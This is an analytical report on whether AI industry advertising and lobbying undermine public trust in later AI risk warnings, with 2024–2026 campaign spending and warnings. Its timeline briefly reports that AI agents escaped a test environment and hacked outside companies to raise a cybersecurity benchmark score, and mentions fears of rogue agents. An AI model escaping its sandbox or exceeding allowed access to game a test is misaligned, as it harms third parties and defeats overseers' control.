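# Whether campaigns promoting AI's benefits undermine public trust in later warnings about its risks

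## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily on telling the public how useful it is, and some governments promote it too. Over the same years, executives and researchers, some of them at those companies, have warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Critics of the promotion think that people who have heard too much one-sided good news about AI will not believe later warnings. "Benefit promotion" means one-sided communication that aims to raise support for a technology by stressing its benefits, including efforts to prevent opposition from forming. A "warning" is a public statement, by anyone, that a technology carries a serious risk.

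The worry that promotion undermines public trust is older than the present AI industry. Science communication researchers have long raised it about genetics, stem cells and nanotechnology, usually under the name "hype", but evidence for it has been slower to arrive. Master and Resnik (2013), in *Hype and Public Trust in Science*, observed that many scholars say hyping biotechnology reduces public trust, but that little is known about whether it does. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the social resilience of science, states without qualification that hype "spends down public trust" and cites Master and Resnik, who had treated this as an open question. Nerlich (2012) pointed out that the link is very hard to test because it depends on how one defines "hype", "public" and "trust".

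### The chain, and where it can break

The claim is that people who see campaigns promoting AI's benefits come to regard them as one-sided or false, therefore trust the source less, and as a result are less inclined to believe a later warning about AI's risks.

Suppose a company runs advertisements for two years in which its assistant helps nurses write up their notes, while its spokespeople call talk of danger overblown. Then its chief executive announces that the next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. For the claim to be true of a particular viewer, she must have noticed the advertisements, which many people skip. She must also have decided that they left something out, which she may not have done if the assistant works well for her. If she did think them slanted, she may have expected that of advertising, so her already low opinion of the company may not have changed.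 Even if her opinion of the company does fall, she may conclude that the danger must be serious if even this company admits it.

An effect also weakens as it passes through more steps. Suppose a shift of one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread) at each step moved the next by 0.4 of a standard deviation, which would be a strong result in social psychology. Over three such links, a shift of one standard deviation at the start would move belief in the warning by 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06 of a standard deviation, assuming promotion affected that belief in no other way.

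One-sided messaging does not necessarily reduce trust. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes Chang's research on students' responses to health news. Students who read contradictory stories found them less credible, and thought worse of health research, than students who read one-sided ones. Chang's explanation is that people dislike feeling uncertain and judge the message more harshly as a result.

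An opposing argument is that trust can fall even when nobody believes the promotion. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of benefits, or of the evidence for them, and argues that it signals a willingness to put the audience at risk. A viewer who disbelieves an advertisement still learns something about whoever paid for it. But Intemann is a philosopher writing about *warranted* trust, the trust that people have good reason to give. Her argument establishes that hype gives people a reason for distrust, but she offers no experiments, which would be needed to show whether people act on that reason.

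### Distrusting the source, believing the alarm

Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, use an earlier definition of trust as a tendency to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of someone else. For public messages, this means an audience's willingness to rely on a source. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving that reliance, and the standard account, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, divides it into ability, benevolence and integrity. A survey can measure only *perceived* trustworthiness, which is how the audience rates the source. A fall in trust is therefore not always a loss, because people who stop relying on a company that doesn't deserve it have become better calibrated.

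Credibility is narrower than trust. It is how far an audience believes a source on a given matter, and it depends on how expert and honest the audience thinks the source is. A company can be credible about how fast its models are improving but not at all credible about whether they are safe. This distinction matters here because people may stop believing a company's reassurances but still believe its warnings.

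There is decent evidence that people trust warnings more than reassurances. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, found that people trusted research results pointing to a health risk more than results pointing to little risk, regardless of the source's credibility. Their confidence in a result also increased with the danger it indicated.

*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports an experiment that comes closer to the AI case. Participants said how eight events at a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers. The managers caught a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or rightly judged that all was well, and each time they either told the public or kept quiet. Covering up a missed danger damaged trust by far the most. Openly admitting a false alarm raised trust, even more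 than openly reporting a correct one did. Whether the managers were right mattered surprisingly little. The journal version, *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006), reports the general result that people favoured managers who accepted signs of danger over managers who dismissed them. Promotion that plays down danger looks a lot like dismissing those signs.

People may still disbelieve warnings about AI, because the extra weight they give bad news seems to depend on what they already think of the hazard. White, Pahl and colleagues tested this on food additives in *Trust in Risky Messages* (2003). According to Eiser and White, bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked colourings. With vitamins, which people like, good news tended to have the larger effect. So people who already dislike AI should find warnings easy to believe, but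 enthusiasts may not. Eiser and White also tested only single events. They mention the boy who cried wolf but leave open what effect several false alarms in a row would have.

Responses to a warning also depend on motive inference, an audience's judgement of why a source is saying something. A company's alarm is more persuasive if it looks like a warning against interest, one that the audience believes will hurt the company. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI warnings often don't look like this, because saying a technology could end civilisation also advertises how capable it is, whether or not the speaker intends it. Participants in the food-additive studies had no reason to think that a finding of harm was meant to sell the additive, so those studies are a poor guide if many people hear AI warnings the way Serazio does.

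### Who gives the warning, and what changes

"Promotion undermines warnings" is really four claims, because the person giving the warning may have had nothing to do with the promotion.

Every step in the chain applies directly when the company that ran the promotion also gives the warning. The company has contradicted itself, which may make it look dishonest or make the warning look like an admission.

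When the warning comes from a different company than the one that ran the campaign, the claim requires spillover, in which a loss or gain of trust in one source spreads to others. Eiser and White found some spillover among doctors. After people read about a doctor who wrongly judged a situation safe, they trusted that doctor considerably less, and their trust in doctors generally fell by a smaller amount. People may lump AI companies together at least as easily as they do doctors.

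A government body is less closely tied to the promotion, unless the government has itself promoted AI, in which case people may judge its warnings against what it said before. Governments also tend to start with low public trust. In Eiser and White's two postal surveys, on mobile phones and on building over old industrial land, business and government scored low on trust while scientists and medics scored high.

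The claim is weakest when the warning comes from an independent scientist. Promotion could even increase trust in that warning, since people who no longer trust the companies may pay more attention to someone outside them. In AI, it is unclear who counts as independent. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, warned the public as a former insider, and some of the audience will have associated him with the company and some with its critics.

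Whether a warning succeeds also depends on what it is supposed to achieve. It may lead people to believe that the risk exists, to trust the speaker, or to act or support rules, and these outcomes do not change together. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. Warnings therefore appear to have reached far more of these voters if success is measured by belief rather than political priority.

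Commentators often conflate outcomes such as perceived risk and trust. A September 2026 poll found that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the poll to mean that most Americans believe what AI leaders tell them. That does not follow, because respondents could have got the idea from scientists, films or their own unease, and still think AI leaders are liars. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) avoids this mistake by treating trust in companies, trust in government, perceived risk and support for slowing or banning AI separately in its analysis of a survey of 1,099 Americans.

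### The rival claims

At least three other explanations fit the same rough facts. Promotion may have no effect, because people discount it as they discount most advertising. It may make a later warning *more* striking by contrast. Or earlier warnings may have already damaged trust, and promotion came too late to matter.

The advocacy group Public Citizen gives a chronology for that last story in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*. The group says AI companies spent years warning of catastrophe and disruption and only afterwards tried to win the public over. Public Citizen campaigns against these companies, and advertising and warning have surely overlapped more than its account allows, but the ordering is a serious possibility. Exaggerated warnings can undermine trust too, according to Intemann, who treats alarmism, the inappropriate exaggeration of risks, as closely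 related to hype. Serazio recalls that prominent figures called for a pause on stronger AI systems in March 2023, in much the same terms as the warnings of 2026. Some people will have taken the 2023 call as a false alarm and others as an early warning.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Each participant would read a neutral text about AI, a promotional one, or an old warning that has not come true, and then everyone would read the same new warning. If promotion undermines warnings, the promotional group should believe the new warning less than the neutral group does. If promotion has no effect, the two groups should believe it equally, and if the contrast with promotion makes the warning more convincing, the promotional group should believe it more. If old warnings reduce trust, the group that read one should believe the new warning less than the neutral group does.

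### What each kind of evidence can show

That design depends on random assignment, where chance decides who reads what. Otherwise, people who saw a lot of AI advertising might differ from the rest in age, job or politics, and any of those could explain a gap in trust. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the text, so a gap larger than chance would produce comes from the text. The closest match to the claim is a sequential experiment, which gives people a first message and then later information, and measures the change in trust. However, reading two texts ten minutes apart is a poor approximation of seeing years of advertising.

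Researchers usually report the gap as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If trust on a seven-point scale averages 4.3 after the neutral text and 4.0 after the promotional one, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then *d* is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If you pick one person at random from each group, the reader of the neutral text will be the more trusting about 56 times in 100 when *d* is 0.2 and about 64 times when it is 0.5, compared with 50 if there is no effect. An experiment needs roughly 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, so a small study that finds nothing doesn't rule out an effect of this size. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three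 experiments with 6,489 people in total, and a sample that large can give a conclusive result.

Preregistration means that researchers put on record, before they see the data, what they will test and how. It stops them from running a dozen analyses and reporting only the one that worked. A study by Pauer and colleagues shows why this matters. A well-known study from 2000, with 90 students, had found that trust in authorities went with lower perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about the hazard. Pauer and colleagues preregistered a repeat with 1,070 people and 33 risks, and found that the link was instead slightly stronger among people who felt well informed. They also found that trust mattered more to people who felt little personal control over a risk. But they had described that analysis only vaguely beforehand, so they call it exploratory, meaning that a later study would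 need to confirm it.

Surveys measure opinion in real populations, but they are poor at showing what causes it. In Pauer and colleagues' data, people with less trust in authorities tended to see more risk (a correlation of −0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in perceived risk). Distrust may make hazards look worse, but people who fear a technology may equally come to distrust whoever is in charge of it. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, wants researchers to test this second possibility with experiments, since most existing studies are surveys.

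Historical cases of official reassurance followed by bad news involve years of exposure and real consequences, which experiments lack, but no one can rerun them without the reassurance. Records of AI campaigns show who said what and when, which helps establish whether warnings or promotion came first, but they don't show how audiences responded. Practices that have kept trust in other fields are evidence about remedies if AI resembles those fields closely enough. No known study follows the full sequence for AI, from promotion through lost trust to disbelief in a later warning, so the case has to rely on studies of individual steps, most of them about other technologies.

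## The record of AI promotion and AI warnings, 2024 to 2026

Three American campaigns that promote AI, or politicians friendly to it, have announced budgets totaling about $265 million. The trade association TechNet announced $25 million, a political network called Leading the Future planned $140 million for the 2026 midterm elections, and a group promoting President Trump's AI agenda announced $100 million. These are the sponsors' own figures, and they exclude AI companies' spending on ordinary product advertising. Much less than $265 million has gone into telling people that AI will benefit them. Most of what Leading the Future has paid out went to groups whose election ads seldom mention AI, and some of the network's effort went into defeating politicians who want to regulate the industry.

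Super PACs and 501(c)(4)s do most of this spending. A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited donations to pay for election advertising independently of the candidates, but it must name its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the US tax code, is a nonprofit that can campaign on political issues without naming its donors. Critics call its funds "dark money".

### Selling the benefits

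TechNet, whose members are technology executives, launched "AI for America" while Joe Biden was president. According to TechNet's launch statement, the first ad, "What If", showed AI helping to solve major problems and stressed responsible development. It ran first in the Washington, D.C. market, so lawmakers and their staff were among its earliest viewers. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, called the initiative "a more balanced, fact-based conversation" and said that addressing AI's "genuine risks" was crucial. She did not specify those risks and complained that too much discussion of AI dwelt on "hypotheticals of what could go wrong". A balanced message aims to inform people about benefits, risks and uncertainties. TechNet's campaign acknowledged risks but set out to promote AI's benefits, so it is closer to promotion.

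Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, found in federal filings that Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders had given the network $125 million. The difference may come from other donors, or from pledges and nonprofit money that don't show up in filings.

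The Leading the Future network makes its public case for AI mostly through a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI. When Build American AI launched in 2025, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The network's leaders promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities". The first big push, a $10 million campaign that began on November 24, 2025, mainly urged Congress to pass a national AI policy that would override state rules. The organisers planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. These campaign details come from a CNBC story reprinted in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*.

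Later advertising moved closer to benefit promotion. In 2026 Build American AI planned more messages in Washington about AI's "positive impact" on business and workers, as part of what it called a multimillion-dollar advertising push. The network also thinks that getting people to use AI, even just to download an app, helps to counter "AI-doomer" sentiment, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. So at least part of this promotion is meant to make warnings less persuasive. If it works as its sponsors hope, people will doubt warnings because they have come to like AI, not because they have lost trust in whoever promoted it. If a survey found less belief in warnings after such a campaign, researchers could not tell which of these was the cause unless the survey also asked about trust.

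On August 31, 2026, Build American AI announced a campaign in favour of data centres, the large computing sites that AI depends on and many communities oppose. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that the group had about $50 million in cash and planned to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group's message was that the United States should build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. It praised Texas for making companies pay for the power and infrastructure they use. The campaign addressed local worries about bills, water and land, but not whether advanced AI is safe.

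Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to a CNN story carried by the California broadcaster KION.

### Governments as promoters

Industry promotion and government promotion of AI are hard to separate in the United States. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, runs a $100 million ad campaign for the administration's AI agenda through a group called the Innovation Council. The group's website quotes Trump as saying of the AI race, "America is going to win it." MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reports that Budowich does not plan to name the donors. The group grades lawmakers on their support for the administration's AI priorities and will use the grades to decide whom to fund. Its top grades went to members of both parties, including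 the Democratic senator Chris Coons.

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also set out to speed up the use of AI, though both called for government evaluation of advanced models. Few voters will have read either plan, and they are more likely to have heard President Trump's remarks. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Some people will remember that remark if his administration ever needs to warn the public about an AI danger.

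### Going after opponents

In a mission statement quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Leading the Future says it exists to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" and "those who support that agenda". Build American AI's founders likewise promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill on safety rules for the largest AI companies. Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation, backed him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores lost. Both sides said they wanted a federal standard for AI, but they disagreed,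 largely over how strict it should be and what states could do in the meantime.

Critics also accuse the network of less open methods. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, attacked it for running influencer ads without disclosing who had paid for them. The group also cited research by The Midas Project, another watchdog, that linked Leading the Future to a fake news site. According to Tech Oversight, AI bots on the site posed as reporters to gather damaging material on AI safety advocates. These accusations come from opponents and deserve some caution. But audiences could hold such methods against a source more than they would a rosy advertisement, because the methods deceive people about who is speaking.

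### Half a million supporters

Build American AI also worked to show that ordinary people agreed with it. In the spring of 2026, it said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" through online petitions and digital outreach, and that they were calling and writing to Congress. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* reported the announcement and the group's goal of reaching a million by the end of May.

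Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* then looked at where the names came from. Using data from Google and Meta, it found that ads asking people to sign up had drawn 10 to 12 million views by early March and had cost $500,000 to $600,000, or a little over a dollar a name if nearly all the names came from the ads. The ads invited people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by giving their contact details. Some read like calls *for* regulation, with lines such as "Congress must act now", but in its template letter to lawmakers the group asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". The people on the list appear to be real, but it is unclear how many of them would recognise the group's position as their own.

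Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had used a similar method before the 2024 elections. It created a nonprofit that recruited ordinary supporters as "crypto advocates", which made the industry's demands look less like those of a few rich executives. Transformer notes that Chris Lehane, often credited with that strategy, is now OpenAI's chief of global affairs.

The list affects trust only if people find out how it came about. Lawmakers and journalists who follow AI policy probably know by now, but few of the millions of people who saw the ads are likely to know.

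### Election ads that hardly mention AI

Leading the Future funded online ads that did not mention AI. One told Democratic voters in Utah that they could trust the congressional candidate Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another, in Texas, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

Koltai found these ads in an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates, and concluded that the AI industry's political ads "often do not mention AI at all". In April, the Texas Tribune (2026) had reported that most ads by these super PACs did not explicitly mention AI. The newspaper linked this to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres nearby.

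Spending gives a rough idea of how large this category is. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the end of October 2026. Of that, 77 percent went to two groups: $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, its Republican counterpart. Some of the two groups' ads may discuss AI, so this share doesn't measure how many ads leave it out. The figures also omit some of Build American AI's spending, because a 501(c)(4) reports much less than a super PAC. Still, they suggest that the super PAC spent several times as much on election work as on anything that could be called benefit promotion.

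An ad that never mentions AI can't exaggerate AI's benefits, so it can't make viewers feel cheated when they later hear a warning. It can affect trust in AI companies mainly when someone exposes who paid for it. Voters may then conclude that the industry had something to hide. Experiments on front groups in other industries offer some evidence of how strong that reaction is.

Besides Koltai's investigation, there was a complaint that the watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed with the Federal Election Commission on May 5, 2026. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses American Mission and Think Big of passing payments through shell companies to conceal what they were buying. But a legal complaint, or an investigation published the day before the election, reaches far fewer people than a television campaign does. Loyalty to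 their own side may also weaken the effect of such exposures on partisan voters who liked the ad and the candidate.

Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Many of them were running in safe seats, though, and by the autumn the industry was largely staying out of close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

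### Money on the other side

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also funds advocacy, but in favor of regulation. By mid-July 2026 it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By November it had given $40 million in total. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to super PACs associated with the group.

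Public First Action's tactics resemble those of the other side. It has passed about $24 million to three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. In Texas, the super PACs ran ads praising a Republican and a Democrat, and these ads did not mention AI either. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its money on condition that nobody spend it on elections. Since the nonprofit need not disclose its donors, outsiders can't easily check which money paid for what. Transformer points out that Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor at the time was a technology company worth $380 billion. Voters who learn that Anthropic has funded the group may read the company's warnings as part of a political campaign.

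The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, does not sell AI. In February 2026 it launched $8 million of ads under the name "Protect What's Human", which Combs describes in *'Protect what's human'*. One ad is about whether children will still have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Another includes the line "our hands built America" and ends with a call to regulate AI. The institute is known for warnings about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), but these ads are about family and work. They are one-sided too, so people who resent slanted messages about AI were getting them from both sides.

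### The warnings of 2026

Promotion and warnings overlapped, which makes the claim harder to test than if the promotion had come first. Build American AI announced its data-centre campaign a month after the employees' letter in the list below and eight days before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so a resident of Ohio could have seen both kinds of message in the same fortnight. The main public warnings of 2026 were:

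- January 26: Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on AI's imminent risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.
- April 7: Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This disclosure and the next two appear in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
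- June 4: Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, the first leading AI company to do so. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.
- July 21: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.
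- July 28: Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the first day's count of signatures, and the number passed 1,200 by the next day.
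- September 8: Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The warning drew 142 million views on the social network X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who remained at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of it at over 10 percent within a decade.
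- September 12: Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet. Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts.
- November: Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including outside testing and government power to block risky training. On December 1, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for his ideas outside Anthropic.

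Several of these warnings also contain promotion. The employees' letter begins by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Amodei's September essay opens with the prediction that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, then turns to the risks. Because he discusses the dangers too, this is not one-sided promotion. But a listener who thinks the cures are hype has some reason to question the warning about rogue agents, since both forecasts come from the same person and assume very fast progress.

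### Who has done both

The table sets each company's part in the promotion against its part in the warnings.

| Company | Link to promotion | Link to warnings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its president is a major donor to Leading the Future | Disclosed the July hacking incident; endorsed the employees' letter; Altman backed the slowdown |
| Meta | Founded a super PAC partly to counter state AI rules | Senior research staff signed the letter |
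| Google DeepMind | A research director spoke at a TechNet event | Staff signed the letter; Hassabis backed the slowdown |
| Anthropic | None of the pro-industry campaigns above; Amodei's essays predict enormous benefits | Called for a pause mechanism; endorsed the letter; Amodei called for the slowdown |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | None of the campaigns above | Musk backed the slowdown |

OpenAI is the clearest case. Altman said the company helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, and thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Meanwhile, Brockman was financing a network that opposes most of the rules people who fear AI want. Koltai links to an October 2026 Reuters report that Brockman had himself urged AI safeguards while the group he funds opposed regulation.

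Even so, I doubt that many people could see this contradiction. Brockman gave the money personally, Leading the Future passed some of it to Build American AI, and Build American AI's name appeared on the ads. To distrust Altman's warning because of the ads, a viewer would have to know all of that and treat Brockman, Altman and OpenAI as one source. A viewer who lumps the AI industry together needs to know much less, so distrust seems more likely to come from spillover across the industry than from noticing that one company contradicted itself. The contradiction is weaker still for Meta, because its researchers signed the letter as individuals, while the company runs the super PAC.

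Politicians and investors who do follow these connections quickly questioned the motives behind the warnings. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would prove the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies that helped write them. Musk had a commercial interest too, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

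The companies did sometimes appear to act against their own interests, which could lead an audience to see their warnings the same way. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face incident. In an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Yet the companies kept spending heavily on more powerful models, and Axios observed that people who hear catastrophic warnings from a company in that position may take them for hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". People could have either suspicion without having seen any pro-AI advertisements.

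## Why promotion could lower or raise belief in a later warning

When an AI company warns of disaster, people have to guess its motive, and the company's past advertising is one clue. Some psychological theories imply that this advertising makes the warning less believable, and others imply the opposite. The difference depends mostly on what listeners think the company has to gain from the warning.

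### What people learn from advertisements

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn about persuasion and use that knowledge to cope with new attempts to persuade them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. According to Friestad and Wright, people use an advertisement to revise their opinion of the advertiser as well as of the product. For example, someone who watches an ad in favour of data centres may form a view of both data centres and whoever paid for the ad.

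When a company that has advertised heavily issues a warning, its audience already has an idea of what the company wants. The model implies that people will discount the warning if they take it as another attempt to sell them something. But this applies only if they recognised the earlier messages as promotion, which is easy with a television commercial and harder with an influencer's video that doesn't mention a sponsor.

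Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined the results of 61 papers and found that disclosing sponsorship made people recognise sponsored content more often and resist it more. It also lowered credibility and people's opinions of the brand and the source. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), reports that persuasion knowledge usually leads people to judge marketers' actions less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. These results support the early steps of the claim about AI, but they concern reactions to the promotion itself. A viewer who thinks less of a sponsored video may still believe its sponsor on a different subject months later.

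Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, analysed 140 papers and found that consumers' persuasion knowledge rose with advertising spending up to a point, then declined. The public could therefore be less wary of a very large campaign than of a moderate one.

### Speaking against one's own side

The main reason to expect promotion to raise belief in a later warning comes from an experiment that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published in 1978. Participants read about a town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of the environmental side. Participants learned either that he had worked with industry or with environmentalists, or that he was speaking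 to company workers or to people who wanted a clean river. His speech was more persuasive when his past or his audience would have led people to expect a pro-industry speech.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) distinguishes two biases that participants could suspect in a speaker. A "knowledge bias" means that the speaker's background has distorted his view of the facts. A "reporting bias" means that he knows the facts but something, such as a hostile crowd, discourages him from stating them. When a lawyer said what his background predicted, participants thought him sincere but doubted that he was right. When he said what his audience wanted, they thought him insincere as well. If he went against his background or his audience, the most likely remaining explanation was that the facts had convinced him. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) report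 that research has consistently found that audiences trust speakers more when they defy the audience's expectations in this way.

Promotion can create those expectations. A chief executive who has spent years praising AI may seem like a true believer (a knowledge bias) or a salesman (a reporting bias). Either way, a warning from that executive is more surprising than the same warning from a lifelong critic of AI, so the earlier promotion should make the warning more convincing.

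But the surprise helps only if the warning seems to go against the speaker's interest. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, had people value used cars with the help of estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral parties. A low estimate from the seller's friend clearly goes against the seller's interest. It is much less clear whether an AI company is acting against its own interest when it says its product is dangerous, and some Americans tell pollsters they regard such warnings as marketing.

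In her own experiment, Wood tested whether the effect holds when the audience strongly disagrees with the message. She gave 288 female psychology students two interviews with "Jim H.", supposedly another student. In the first, Jim was strongly for or against unlimited free speech, though a control group did not see this information. In the second, he argued mildly or firmly against the reader's view on restricting pornography on campus. Readers thought Jim less biased when he contradicted his stance on free speech, and they attributed his position more to the factual evidence. According to Wood's discussion section, they also moved further towards his position, although one sentence in her results section reports the opposite, apparently by mistake.

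The pattern was the same for firm and mild statements, although Wood had expected readers to reject a firm statement of an opposing view whatever they thought of Jim's motives. That is somewhat encouraging for people who warn about extinction, since many listeners find such warnings extreme. However, the students rated Jim less objective when he was firm.

The effect on opinion was weak, however. Students' opinions differed depending on whether Jim was surprising or predictable, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The control group is the closer match to people who haven't seen any AI promotion, so Wood's results give little reason to think that promotion would make a warning much more persuasive. Wood also cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said the expected thing was slightly less credible than one about whom the audience had no expectations,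 but just as persuasive.

Her figures also show that the effect shrinks at each step. Among students who read the surprising version of Jim, those who gave one standard deviation more credit to the facts rated him, on average, 0.24 standard deviations more unbiased. An increase of one standard deviation in that rating went with 0.40 standard deviations more opinion change. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.10 standard deviations between crediting the facts and changing opinion.

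A speaker's motives may matter less to people who care about the subject. *The Bi-directional Relationship* (2018) describes a 1981 experiment by Petty and others in which a message's persuasiveness depended on the source's reliability when the issue had little personal relevance, and on the strength of the arguments when it had a lot. Wood's students didn't think the pornography issue was very important, and they recalled fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them, perhaps because they had already decided to believe him. So promotion should affect the response to a warning most among people who pay little attention to AI, although they are also the least likely to remember who promoted it.

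### Bad news, lost trust and prior opinions

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and colleagues had shown people 45 statements about the running of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White report a reanalysis on a scale from −7 to +7, in which the bad statements lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and the good ones raised it by 3.07. Statements about falsified records and drunk employees lowered trust the most. Among the good statements, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust the most, and giving to local charities raised it the least.

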